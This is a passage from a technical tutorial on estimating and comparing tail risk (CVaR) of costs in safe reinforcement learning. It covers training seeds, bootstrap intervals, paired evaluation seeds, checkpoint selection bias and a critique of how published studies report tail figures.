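In the first case, A has a CVaR of 0 and B has a CVaR of 100, so their average is 50. Pooling the episodes reduces the share of bad ones from 20% in B to 10% overall. That is still enough to fill the whole tail, so the pooled CVaR is 100.

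The pooled CVaR is never below the average of the seeds' CVaRs when each seed contributes the same number of episodes. With 100 episodes from each of two policies, the average uses the ten worst episodes of each. The pooled CVaR uses the 20 worst episodes overall, and no other 20 episodes can have a higher mean. This is the concavity of CVaR under mixing again. If the numbers of episodes differ, the pooled CVaR can be lower than the average. With 900 episodes of A and 100 of B in the first case, only 2% of the pooled episodes are bad, and the pooled CVaR is about 20, compared with an average of 50.

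In the second case, the pooled CVaR is higher than that of either policy. B's worst 10% of episodes consists of 5% at 100 and 5% at 0, and pooling replaces those zeros with episodes of A, which cost 50. In the third case, the average CVaR equals the pooled CVaR because a threshold of 0 minimises the CVaR formula for all ten policies. The two are equal whenever nonzero costs are rarer than α under every policy, and both are then the overall mean cost divided by α.

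The difference matters for the SAC-Lagrangian test from the opening section. Yang and colleagues pooled 100 episodes from each of three policies and found a CVaR of 141.8. If each policy contributed ten of the 30 worst episodes, the average of the three policies' CVaRs is also 141.8. If all 30 came from one policy, the average could be as low as about 47, if the other two policies had almost no cost.

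Each summary suits a different use:

- The average of CVaRs is the tail to expect from one new training run, if the resulting policy will then run for many episodes.
- The pooled CVaR describes a fleet in which every robot has its own separately trained policy, or a system that someone retrains before each use. It is the average cost of the worst α of all those episodes.
- The worst seed shows how bad a training run can turn out, but only among the runs that the evaluator happened to make.

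The highest CVaR estimate across seeds tends to rise as the evaluator trains more policies, so it doesn't estimate a fixed quantity. If one training run in five produces a dangerous policy, the chance of getting at least one is 49% with three seeds and 89% with ten. Noise in the individual estimates also pushes the maximum up. Ten identical policies with exponentially distributed costs of mean 10 all have a true CVaR of 33.0, but if each is run for 100 episodes, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 39. Re-estimating the CVaR of the policy that looked worst, using only new episodes, removes this error.

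If a few seeds all succeed, that is only weak evidence that a new seed will. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains each variant of its algorithm with 50 seeds. When all 50 reach a given stage of the task, the paper's 95% interval for the chance that a new seed will reach it runs from 92.9% to 100%. With three successes out of three, the same formula gives a lower end of 44%, so more than half of training runs could still fail.

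### Counting the training run as part of the risk

*How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026), an operations management paper, studies the pooled quantity directly. It considers a firm that learns a decision, such as how much stock to order, from past data and then faces a new outcome. The paper defines the combined-risk CVaR over the training sample, any randomness in the policy, and the outcome. The firm estimates this quantity if it repeats the whole process many times, with new training data each time, and pools the losses. If it keeps one learned decision and observes many outcomes, it estimates the CVaR of that decision alone.

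They compare the combined-risk CVaR with the lowest CVaR that any fixed decision could achieve, and split the excess into two parts:

$$\text{excess} = \big(\text{average CVaR} - \text{best CVaR}\big) + \big(\text{combined-risk CVaR} - \text{average CVaR}\big) .$$

The first bracket comes from worse decisions. The paper calls the second the sample-risk premium, which can be positive even when every learned decision is optimal. In its example, the training data determine which of two actions a rule chooses. Both actions have a CVaR of 1, but the combined-risk CVaR is 1.25. If expected cost replaced CVaR, the premium would be zero, because averaging the policies' mean costs gives the overall mean.

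The premium exists because the pooled tail has a single threshold, while each policy's own CVaR uses the threshold that is optimal for that policy. Besbes and Rieger prove that the premium is zero exactly when one threshold is optimal for almost every policy that training can produce. They also give an upper limit that an evaluator can compute, which is the CVaR of the policies' VaRs minus the mean of those VaRs. For the first pair of policies in the table, the VaRs are 0 and 100, so the limit is 100 − 50 = 50, which equals the gap between the average and the pooled figure. For the second pair, the VaRs are 50 and 0, so the limit is 25, and the gap is 12.5.

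In the paper's numerical examples, which use a standard method that picks the decision with the lowest CVaR on the training sample, the premium makes up about 74% to 97% of the excess. The premium can also shrink more slowly than the rest of the excess as the training sample grows, if many outcomes share the cost at the threshold and that cost moves with the decision. These results are for a single number chosen from independent observations, so the percentages are weak evidence about a neural network trained by trial and error. The large group of zero-cost episodes in safety tasks also doesn't meet the condition for slower shrinkage, because their shared cost stays at zero when the policy changes. The inequality still applies, since its proof requires only that the test outcome be independent of the randomness in training.

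### When extra episodes stop helping

Suppose an evaluator trains S policies, runs each for n episodes and averages the S estimates of CVaR. The error has two sources. The policies have different true CVaRs, with variance τ² from seed to seed, and each estimate has its own sampling error. Write σ² for the quantity V/α from the planning rule, averaged over the policies, so that one estimate has a sampling variance of about σ²/n. Then

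$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) \approx \frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2}{S\,n} .$$

Extra episodes reduce only the second term. Even with unlimited episodes, the standard error can't fall below $\tau/\sqrt S$.

Suppose each policy's cost is a fixed amount plus an exponentially distributed cost with mean 10, and the fixed amounts have a standard deviation of 15 across seeds. Then τ² is 225 and σ² is 1,900. The table uses the exact sampling variance for exponential costs.

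| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Total episodes | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 9.0 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 8.7 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 8.7 | −0.005 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 4.9 | −0.4 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 3.6 | −3.7 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 2.8 | −0.4 |

With three seeds, running a hundred times as many episodes lowers the standard error by only 4%. Spreading the original 300 episodes over 30 seeds lowers it by 60%. However, each seed's estimate is then the maximum of ten episode costs, which has a bias of −3.7, and averaging over more seeds doesn't remove that bias.

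The two terms are equal at n = σ²/τ², which is about 8 episodes here. With ten times as many, sampling error adds only about 5% to the standard error. Running more episodes than that adds little information about the algorithm, but estimating a particular policy's cost with a relative error of 5% still takes the roughly 700 episodes given by the planning rule.

Training a policy usually costs far more than running it, so the cheapest design isn't the one with the most seeds. If one training run costs as much as R test episodes, the variance for a given total cost is lowest at

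$$n = \sqrt{R\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}} .$$

A training run of ten million steps is as long as 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, so R = 10,000. In the example, this gives about 290 episodes per seed.

The formula assumes that each policy is tested on its own independent episodes. If all the policies face the same layouts, they share part of their sampling error, and averaging over seeds doesn't remove that part.

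The pooled CVaR depends even more on the number of seeds, because with few seeds it is also biased. Suppose training produces the table's first pair of policies with equal probability: A, which always costs 0, and B, which costs 100 in 20% of episodes. The true pooled CVaR is 100. With three seeds, there is a 1/8 chance that none produces B, and the pooled estimate is then 0. It is 67 if one seed produces B and 100 if two or three do. Its expected value is 75 with three seeds and 88 with ten, however many episodes the evaluator runs. The average of CVaRs has no such bias from the seeds, and its expected value is the correct 50 with any number of them.

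### Resampling seeds and episodes

An ordinary bootstrap over episodes treats the trained policies as fixed, so its interval leaves out the variance between seeds. In the example with three seeds and 100 episodes each, it would give a standard error of about 2.5 for the average, when the true value is 9.0. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) similarly warns that, in tests of AI agents that operate computer programs, resampling only the individual runs ignores differences between tasks and configurations and dramatically understates the uncertainty.

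A two-level bootstrap resamples the seeds as well. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) uses one to compare two ways of training language-model agents, with three seeds and 10,000 repetitions. Adapted to CVaR, the procedure is:

1. Draw S seeds with replacement from the S trained policies. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each seed drawn, draw n episodes with replacement from that policy's n episodes.
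3. Compute the CVaR for each drawn seed and average the results, or pool the episodes if the pooled CVaR is the target.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Resampling three seeds can give only ten different combinations, however many times it is repeated. *How Much, Then Where* acknowledges that the bootstrap distribution is then discrete and the coverage only approximate. When the bootstrap estimates the average of the policies' CVaRs, all three draws are the worst policy with probability 1/27 (3.7%), and the same is true of the best policy. Both probabilities exceed the 2.5% left out at each end of the interval, so if sampling error is small, the "95%" interval runs from the lowest of the three CVaRs to the highest. If the CVaRs of trained policies follow a symmetric distribution, all three seeds fall on the same side of the true average 25% of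 the time and the interval misses it, so the coverage is about 75%. If one training run in five is bad, three seeds contain no bad policy 51% of the time, and resampling cannot add one.

The interval is also too narrow for a more general reason. According to *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014), bootstrap standard errors for a mean of n values are too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, which is 0.82 for S = 3 seeds. Resampling the episodes widens the interval, because the CVaR estimates already contain sampling error and step 2 adds it again. If the policies barely differ, the procedure overstates the standard error by about 29% with three seeds. Evaluators can avoid counting the sampling error twice by skipping step 2 and keeping each seed's episodes together, but the interval will still be too narrow.

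An interval based on Student's t distribution is a sensible check for the average of CVaRs. With three seeds, the 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors to either side of the average, instead of the 1.96 for a normal distribution. Its coverage is right if the per-seed estimates are roughly normal, which they aren't when an occasional training run goes badly wrong.

*Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, repeated an entire evaluation 1,000 times at each number of seeds and counted how often the 95% bootstrap intervals missed the true value. The intervals became trustworthy only with more than 100 seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment. That figure applies to the paper's own performance measures, and a CVaR across runs would probably need more seeds, since at α = 0.1 it depends on only a tenth of them.

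### Evidence on the number of seeds

Few studies of safety tasks have trained enough policies to measure the spread between seeds. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) could do so in *CRAX* because their benchmark simulates robots on a graphics processor, up to 200 times faster than comparable suites. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight tasks, and scored every final policy by its average reward and cost over 128 episodes. The table shows the half-width of the 95% interval around the mean, as a percentage of the mean, averaged over tasks, algorithms and both scores.

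| Seeds | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

The intervals narrowed slowly beyond five seeds, and Tomilin and colleagues chose ten for their main results. With ten seeds, the interval's half-width was about 5% on two navigation tasks but around 30% on three others. It stayed at about 30% on the hardest tasks even with 20 seeds, because training occasionally fails to produce a useful policy.

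On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three policies happened to be similar, and the next 17 revealed more variation. An evaluator with only three seeds could not have detected this from the results. The same problem arises when a pilot run happens to contain no failures.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separates the sources of variation in more detail. The task comes from XLand-MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, and requires an agent to find and pick up a red ball within 32 steps. He trained two kinds of network with 30 seeds each, then tested every final policy three more times on the same 64 maps. The outcome y of seed s on map m in repetition r is

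$$y_{smr} = \mu + a_s + b_m + (ab)_{sm} + e_{smr} ,$$

where $a_s$ is the effect of the seed, $b_m$ that of the map, $(ab)_{sm}$ captures maps that suit some seeds better than others, and $e_{smr}$ is evaluation noise: the same policy can succeed on a map once and fail on it the next time, because it samples its actions.

For the simpler network, the estimated variances are 0.0032 for seeds, 0.0911 for maps, 0.0184 for combinations of seed and map, and 0.1313 for evaluation noise. Evaluation noise is the largest, but each policy's score is an average over 64 maps, which reduces the noise variance to 0.1313/64 = 0.0021 and leaves the seed variance unchanged. Noise therefore accounts for only 37% of the variance in scores between seeds. For the other network, which has a memory, it accounts for 16%.

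Most of the variation comes from training, so evaluating each policy more times does little to reduce the number of seeds needed. Detecting a true difference of five percentage points between the two networks takes 43 seeds with one evaluation per policy and 36 with three. A difference of ten points takes 11 seeds.

Evaluation noise matters more when the result is a yes-or-no verdict. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each run had "acquired" the task, which required a success rate of at least 75% in two consecutive tests. For the network with memory, evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance in this verdict, and repeating the tests changed it for 8 of the 30 policies. Detecting a ten-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task takes 93 seeds with one evaluation and 46 with three. Comparing a CVaR estimate with a budget also gives a yes-or-no verdict. A policy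 with exponentially distributed costs of mean 7 has a CVaR of 23.1 and so meets a budget of 25, but it fails more than a fifth of 100-episode tests. The number of seeds that pass can therefore vary considerably even if the policies stay the same.

The variance between maps also limits the precision of claims about new maps, though it doesn't affect a comparison of both networks on the same 64 maps. For the simpler network, it alone adds 0.0911/64 to the variance of the average, which corresponds to about 7 percentage points either way in a 95% interval. Adding seeds can't reduce this, so the evaluator would need more maps to get down to 5 points.

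How much the seed matters also varies between fields. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model with different seeds and found training variation roughly twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually report. In *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which trains policies to reach goals from recorded data, the average variance across seeds ranged from 0.001 to 0.006, or a standard deviation of 3 to 8 percentage points in the success rate. Seed variation was too small to explain the differences between algorithms in that study.

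None of these studies measures CVaR, so their seed counts don't transfer directly. Policies trained from different seeds could have similar average costs but CVaRs that differ by a factor of ten. But if nonzero costs are rarer than α under every policy, each CVaR is the mean divided by α, and the relative spread between seeds is the same for CVaR as for the mean. Sampling error is usually larger for CVaR, so repeated testing may help more than it did for the grid-world success rates.

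An evaluator can use a few seeds to estimate how much of the variance in CVaR estimates comes from differences between policies and how much from sampling error. Suppose five policies, tested for 100 episodes each, have CVaR estimates of 22, 30, 35, 41 and 72, with an average squared standard error of 60. The average estimate is 40, and the variance of the five is 368.5. Subtracting the 60 for sampling error leaves about 308 for τ², the variance between policies, which is a standard deviation of nearly 18. (Evaluators usually report a negative result as zero.) The standard error of the average is √(368.5/5) = 8.6, and unlimited episodes per policy would reduce it only to 7.9.

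To reach a standard error of 4, the evaluator would need about 23 seeds with 100 episodes each. This number is rough because the variance was estimated from only five seeds. Even if the per-seed estimates are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the variance corresponds to needing between 9 and 190 seeds.

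## Should two policies be tested on the same evaluation seeds?

Evaluators usually want to know which of several trained policies has the lowest tail cost. Running all of them on the same evaluation seeds can make this comparison much more precise, because a layout that is hard for one policy is often hard for another. This works only if each seed gives every policy the same conditions, and it doesn't make the CVaR estimate for any single policy more precise.

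### What an evaluation seed fixes

A seed sets the starting point of a pseudorandom number generator, so the same seed always produces the same sequence of draws. In a navigation task, the first draws determine the positions of the robot, the hazards and the goal. If the policy samples its actions, the draws for those actions may come from the same generator, a separate one, or an unseeded one. Parallel hardware can add tiny rounding differences that grow over a long episode.

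In some environments, the seed does not affect the starting state. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated humanoid on 20 household tasks, three of which always start from the same state. In the other tasks, resetting a used environment with a given seed at first produced a different robot configuration than a fresh environment did with the same seed. Once the reset also restored the walking controller's internal state, the two runs were bit-for-bit identical.

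Two policies tested on the same seed can stop receiving the same random draws once they act differently. Many simulators take every draw from one central generator, so if one robot touches a box and the simulator draws a random friction value for the contact, every later draw in that run shifts by one place. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes how this destroys most of the correlation between two disease simulations after their first difference. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a placebo vaccine, which protects nobody but still changes later infections because checking whether it worked uses up one draw per recipient.

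Two runs can be kept aligned by computing each draw from the seed and a label for the event, so that the same event gets the same draw in both. Klein and colleagues instead use a separate generator for each kind of decision, and in some applications needed less than a tenth as many simulations for the same standard error. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) applies event labels to a language-model agent that uses simulated office tools. The label contains the tool, the record it acts on and a repeat count, so rewording a request doesn't change whether the tool fails.

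Policies should also have their own random number generator, separate from the environment's. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two agents with neural networks of different sizes, where one global seed controls both the agent and the environment in each run. Initialising the larger network uses more random draws, so the agents start in different places even though both runs use seed 0.

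### Repeatable estimates can still be wrong

A fixed list of seeds lets others reproduce a CVaR estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate than one from any other list of the same length. If the list contains few of the layouts on which a policy fails, everyone who uses it gets the same low estimate, so two laboratories that get matching results from the same list haven't independently confirmed them.

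Rerunning a seed adds nothing if the policy and simulator are deterministic, but it adds some information if the policy samples its actions. Sakib gives a formula for the mean: when a share λ of the variance comes from the environment's draws, G runs on one seed are worth

$$\frac{G}{1+(G-1)\lambda}$$

independent runs. At λ = 0.5, ten runs on one seed are worth about 1.8 runs on different seeds. The same formula applies approximately to CVaR if λ refers to the variance of the excess over the VaR.

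Parallel testing can duplicate seeds by accident. Suppose ten copies of a simulator each run ten episodes of a deterministic policy, all starting from the same seed. The 100 recorded costs are then ten distinct costs, each repeated ten times. At α = 0.1, the worst ten episodes are all copies of the worst one. For exponential costs with mean 10, the standard error is 12.4 instead of 4.3, and the estimate is 3.7 too low on average.

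Overlapping lists are harder to notice. If the first copy uses seeds 1000 to 1009, the second 1001 to 1010, and so on, the 100 episodes cover only 19 seeds. Krishnamachari calls this double counting pseudoreplication. Comparing the starting states of all episodes reveals the duplicates. Equal costs aren't enough to identify them, because many different episodes cost 0.

### How much pairing helps

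Let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be the costs of two policies on seed i, with VaRs $v_A$ and $v_B$. Each CVaR estimate is approximately its VaR plus an average of excesses, so their difference is

$$\hat D \approx v_A - v_B + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(X_i - Y_i), \qquad X_i=(A_i-v_A)^+,\quad Y_i=(B_i-v_B)^+ .$$

The variance of a difference is the sum of the variances minus twice the covariance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat D) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\alpha^2 n} .$$

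With separate seeds, the covariance of X and Y is zero. With shared seeds, it is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], where XY is positive only on seeds where each policy's cost exceeds its own VaR. *Nonparametric methods for comparing distribution functionals for dependent samples* (Dufour and He, 2025) derives this kind of result for a broad class of statistics that includes expected shortfall.

Suppose each policy costs 100 on 5% of layouts and 0 on the rest, with α = 0.1 and n = 1,000. Both VaRs are 0, and each failure adds exactly 1 to a policy's CVaR estimate. The variance of X is 475, so with separate layouts the standard error of the difference between the CVaR estimates is √(950/10), or about 9.7. If the policies share layouts and 80% of their failures coincide, both fail on 4% of the layouts. The covariance is then 400 − 25 = 375, and the standard error falls to √(200/10), or about 4.5. Separate layouts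 would require 4.75 times as many episodes for the same precision.

With shared layouts, the estimated difference is the number of layouts where only A fails minus the number where only B fails, so layouts where both fail cancel out. If the policies never fail on the same layout, the standard error is 10.0, slightly larger than with separate layouts. Pairing therefore has little downside when failures are rare.

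A high correlation between ordinary costs doesn't guarantee that pairing will reduce the variance of the CVaR difference. Suppose both policies cost 40 on the same cluttered half of the layouts and 0 on the other half, except that each policy fails on a different 5% of layouts, spread evenly over both halves, and a failure costs 100. Their costs have a correlation of 0.5, so pairing roughly halves the variance of the difference in means. But the two policies never fail on the same layout, so pairing raises the variance of the CVaR difference by about 5%.

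The type of task probably matters too. In a navigation task, the seed determines whether a hazard lies on the direct route, which affects most policies. In a locomotion task without hazards, the seed changes the starting pose only slightly. Tetteh and Fleming ran one deterministic policy on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, for 200 episodes and found separate clusters of low and high costs. If tiny differences in the starting pose determine which cluster an episode falls into, another policy may have its high-cost episodes on different seeds.

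*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) measured the gain from pairing in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a government learns its tax policy by reinforcement learning. Sharma trained the government with and without the option of a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. Across three training objectives, the correlation between paired outcomes was 0.92 to 0.99 for economic output and 0.68 to 0.96 for wealth inequality. If both outcomes have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, a paired design is as precise as an independent design with 1/(1 − ρ) times as many runs. That factor is about 3 at a correlation of 0.68 and 12 at 0.92.

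Under one objective, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality that ranges from 0 to 1, by an estimated 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. For output per person, the paired interval was a tenth as wide as the unpaired one.

Sharma suggests that each seed leads training towards one of a few fiscal regimes, and that adding basic income rarely changes which one. By the same reasoning, two checkpoints from one training run are more likely to do badly on the same layouts than two policies from unrelated algorithms. But the study covers one simulator, its seeds fix whole training runs, and its outcomes are averages. It doesn't show how often two policies fail on the same test layout.

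### When the best score is too good

Evaluators often choose among many checkpoints, the copies of a policy saved at intervals during training. Choosing is worthwhile because performance can get worse as training continues. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) trained a standard algorithm with 30 seeds on each of seven control tasks and found that common selection rules can miss the best checkpoint by a wide margin. They recommend using separate validation episodes to choose the checkpoint.

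When an evaluator selects the checkpoint with the lowest estimated CVaR, that estimate tends to be too low, an effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose ten checkpoints all have exponential costs with mean 10, so that each has a true CVaR of 33 at α = 0.1. The evaluator tests each on its own 100 episodes and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. The lowest of ten normally distributed values is on average 1.54 standard deviations below their mean. With a standard error of about 4.4, the winning estimate therefore averages roughly 26, about 6.7 too low. Each checkpoint has only a 3% chance of appearing to meet a budget of 25, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about a quarter.

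Testing all checkpoints on the same seeds makes the choice between them more reliable and reduces this bias. If the checkpoints' estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the bias falls to about 3. All the scores still share the error that comes from which seeds were drawn, and choosing among the checkpoints can't remove it.

Published robot results show the same effect in success rates. Zhang and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints per training run on 100 episodes each, and compared the best checkpoint with the average of the last five. Averaged over nine tasks, the best checkpoint scored 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points higher, depending on the method. On a task that involves moving a plate, one method led another by 70.0% to 67.3% on best checkpoints but trailed it by 60.1% to 61.7% on the last five. Part of the gap is real decline late in training. In the most extreme case, success at closing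 a dishwasher fell from 97% to 27%, a drop far too large to be sampling error.

*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) describes a compressed robot policy repaired with further training. The checkpoint chosen for its 24 successes in 36 selection episodes succeeded on 18 of 36 held-out layouts, while the two neighbouring checkpoints succeeded on 20 and 21. The selection layouts had also supplied training data, so the drop probably reflects both selection bias and specialisation to familiar scenes.

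Testing the chosen policy on fresh evaluation seeds removes the selection bias and leaves only the small downward bias of any CVaR estimate. If new episodes are impossible, the correction in Zrnic and Fithian (2024), *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, gives valid intervals for the chosen policy even when the candidates' scores depend on each other, as they do with shared seeds. However, *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that common corrections increase the variance of the estimate, possibly so much that it no longer supports a decision.

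Seeds used in training or tuning can't serve as fresh test seeds. The policy may have learned their layouts, and a designer who adjusts settings after looking at test results is choosing settings that suit those seeds. Zhang and colleagues took their human demonstrations from seeds 1 to 199 and their test episodes from seeds 620,000 upwards. Different seeds help only if they produce different layouts, which they don't in the three tasks that ignore the seed.

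### A procedure for comparing two tails

1. Fix α and the number of episodes. Set aside separate lists of seeds for tuning, for the comparison and for the final test, and check that their starting states differ.
2. Run both policies once on every comparison seed. Check that each seed gives both the same starting state, and use separate generators for the environment and the policy's actions.
3. Compute each policy's CVaR from its own worst episodes, and subtract.
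4. Compute a percentile bootstrap interval for the difference by resampling seeds, keeping the two costs on each seed together.
5. Run the chosen policy on the final list and report its CVaR and upper confidence limit from those episodes alone.

Suppose failures cost 100 and that, on 1,000 layouts, policy A fails on 60 and policy B on 45, with both failing on 40 of the same layouts. The CVaRs at α = 0.1 are 60 and 45, a difference of 15. Resampling seeds while keeping the two policies' results on each seed together gives an interval of about 5 to 25 for the difference, so B has the lower tail. Resampling each policy's episodes separately would give about −5 to 35, which would not settle which policy has the lower tail.

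A permutation test is an alternative. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, compares methods by randomly flipping the signs of paired differences. To compare CVaRs, the evaluator instead swaps the two policies' costs on randomly chosen seeds and recomputes the difference. In the example, this produces a gap of 15 or more in either direction only 0.4% of the time. The test checks whether the policies are interchangeable on each seed, which is a stronger claim than that their CVaRs are equal.

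Like any bootstrap interval, the paired one shrinks to zero width if the sample contains no failures. In Dufour and He's simulations of other statistics, the paired bootstrap worked for moderately heavy tails but not for very large or infinite variance. They also describe a method that uses a separate interval for each policy and therefore works under any dependence between the two samples. An evaluator can do the same with the guaranteed limits for capped costs by computing each policy's limits at 97.5% confidence.

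When a simulator fails to build some scenes, an evaluator should also report how many pairs remain, because the missing scenes may be unusual in other ways. *ChunkTrust* (2026) tests a change to a robot policy in 100 combinations of task and setting, but some scenes failed to build, and only 62 combinations kept exact pairing. The gain was 7.6 percentage points in those 62 and 6.8 overall.

The interval also applies only to the two policies tested. *GreenWAM* (2026), which resamples tasks and then episode pairs, states that its interval excludes variation between training runs.

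The final list of seeds is fresh only until someone acts on its results. If the chosen policy fails the final test and the designer retrains it, that list has become a tuning list, and the next candidate needs a new final list.

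## How well supported are the tail figures in published studies?

Published tail figures rest on very different amounts of data. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) trains policies from recorded data and measures the total reward in their worst episodes, so the bad tail is the low end. For simulated walking robots pushed by random forces, Rigter tests each of the last ten checkpoints on 20 episodes and averages the worst two. For a simulated HIV treatment, Rigter averages the worst ten of 500 episodes per checkpoint. A later version of the same work, *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022), averages the worst 20 of 200 episodes for the HIV task.

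*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ORAC, an algorithm that explores more boldly than WCSAC while still limiting the CVaR of cost. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) tests software agents that defend simulated computer networks. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) trains policies under the constraint that at most 2% of episodes exceed a cost limit.

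| Study | α | Episodes per estimate | Tail count | Training seeds | Uncertainty given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigter, robots | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 5 | Standard deviation across seeds |
| Rigter, HIV | 0.02 | 500 | 10 | 10 | Standard deviation across seeds |
| *One Risk to Rule Them All*, HIV | 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 5 | Standard deviation across seeds |
| McCarthy and colleagues, navigation | 0.5 and 0.25 | 100 | 50 and 25 | 10 | A ± figure |
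| Tetteh and Fleming | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | Mostly 3 | Standard deviation across seeds |
| Bates and colleagues | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | 25 | 95% interval for the mean score only |
| Tangri and Calliess | 0.02 | About 5 to 20, during training | 0.1 to 0.4 | 30 | Standard error, for the share of episodes over the limit |

None of these studies gives an interval for the CVaR of a single policy. A standard deviation across seeds mixes real differences between policies with sampling error, and the reader can't separate the two.

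### Small batches and missing intervals

Each of Rigter's robot scores averages 50 estimates, from ten checkpoints and five seeds, and so uses 100 tail episodes. Averaging doesn't remove the bias that comes from estimating the tail in small batches. For exponential costs, that bias would be about 6% with the worst two of 20 episodes and about 1% with the worst ten of 500. With rewards, it makes the worst episodes look better than they are. This raises the scores of all the competing algorithms, so their ranking is more reliable than the scores themselves.

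Some of these comparisons are very well supported. On the HIV task in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, the paper's risk-averse algorithm and TD3+BC, a standard method that ignores risk, have similar average scores of 73.5 and 70.5. In the worst 10% of episodes, they score 53.9 and 35.8. The standard deviations of these two scores across five seeds are 0.5 and 4.0, so the 18-point gap is about ten standard errors.

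On PointButton1, where a robot has to press the right button while avoiding obstacles, McCarthy and colleagues report a CVaR at α = 0.5 of 9.6 ± 3.5 for ORAC and 11.9 ± 2.8 for WCSAC. With a budget of 10, they conclude that ORAC satisfies the constraint and WCSAC doesn't. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the ten seeds, the 95% intervals are about 7.1 to 12.1 for ORAC and 9.9 to 13.9 for WCSAC. Both include the budget, and the difference between the algorithms is only 1.6 standard errors. If the CVaRs of individual ORAC policies are also roughly normal, more than four in ten of those policies would exceed the budget. The finding that SAC-Lagrangian exceeds the budget is much better supported, because its CVaR is 29.4 ± 6.3.

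Bates and colleagues have the most data per policy, but they too report no interval. They compare ways of rewarding the agent, scoring each by the average number of compromised computers per step. They conclude that sparse rewards, which the agent receives only in a few clearly good or bad situations, produce better defenders with lower risk. The mean and the worst 5% rank the rewards in the same order in Yawning Titan, the simpler of their two simulators, but not in MiniCAGE, which models a company network. In MiniCAGE, the best sparse reward has a lower mean score than the simulator's standard reward (1.29 versus 1.41) but a higher score in the worst 5% (3.11 versus 2.02), contrary to their general conclusion about risk. Without an interval or the individual runs, a reader can't tell whether a few bad training runs caused this reversal.

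### Why one study avoids the empirical CVaR

Tangri and Calliess prove that the relative variance of a CVaR constraint grows in proportion to 1/(αN), where N is the number of episodes per training update. Relative variance here is the variance divided by the square of the true distance between the CVaR and the limit. This result matches the tail-count rule, since αN is the tail count. If each of 20 parallel simulators completes one episode, α = 0.02 gives a tail count of 0.4, and the empirical CVaR is the highest cost in the batch. When they lowered α on IcyLake, a small grid world, the measured variance rose.

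Their algorithm, Canary, instead uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost over all episodes. Cantelli's inequality then limits the chance of reaching a cost ℓ above the mean:

$$P(C \ge \ell) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell-\mu)^2} .$$

For exponential costs with mean 10 and ℓ = 50, the bound is 5.9% and the true probability is 0.67%. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give 0.003%. Tangri and Calliess found that, for their trained policies on one task, a normal distribution understated the share of episodes over the limit by a factor of about two million.

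Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with a finite variance, but it requires the true μ and σ, and a sample without failures underestimates both. The proof that Canary stays stable assumes that nonzero costs occur with probability greater than α, so it doesn't apply to policies that fail very rarely.

The training results favour Canary, which kept violations at or below 2% in 100%, 87% and 87% of seeds on the three tasks, compared with 0%, 87% and 53% for CVaR-CPO, which constrains the CVaR. Canary also earned less reward on all three, so some of its advantage comes from greater caution rather than a steadier estimate. The variance measurements are more direct evidence that the empirical CVaR is unstable at small α, but they apply to small training batches, and an evaluator with a fixed policy can run more episodes.

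### What Tetteh and Fleming found

In a study published in October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming examined how large the cost tail is for standard algorithms, and whether training can bring it within budget without reducing return, the total reward. They first tested five algorithms that constrain expected cost, using three navigation tasks and a budget of 25. The last column below, calculated from the mean and the CVaR, gives the average cost of the 90% of episodes outside the tail.

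| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
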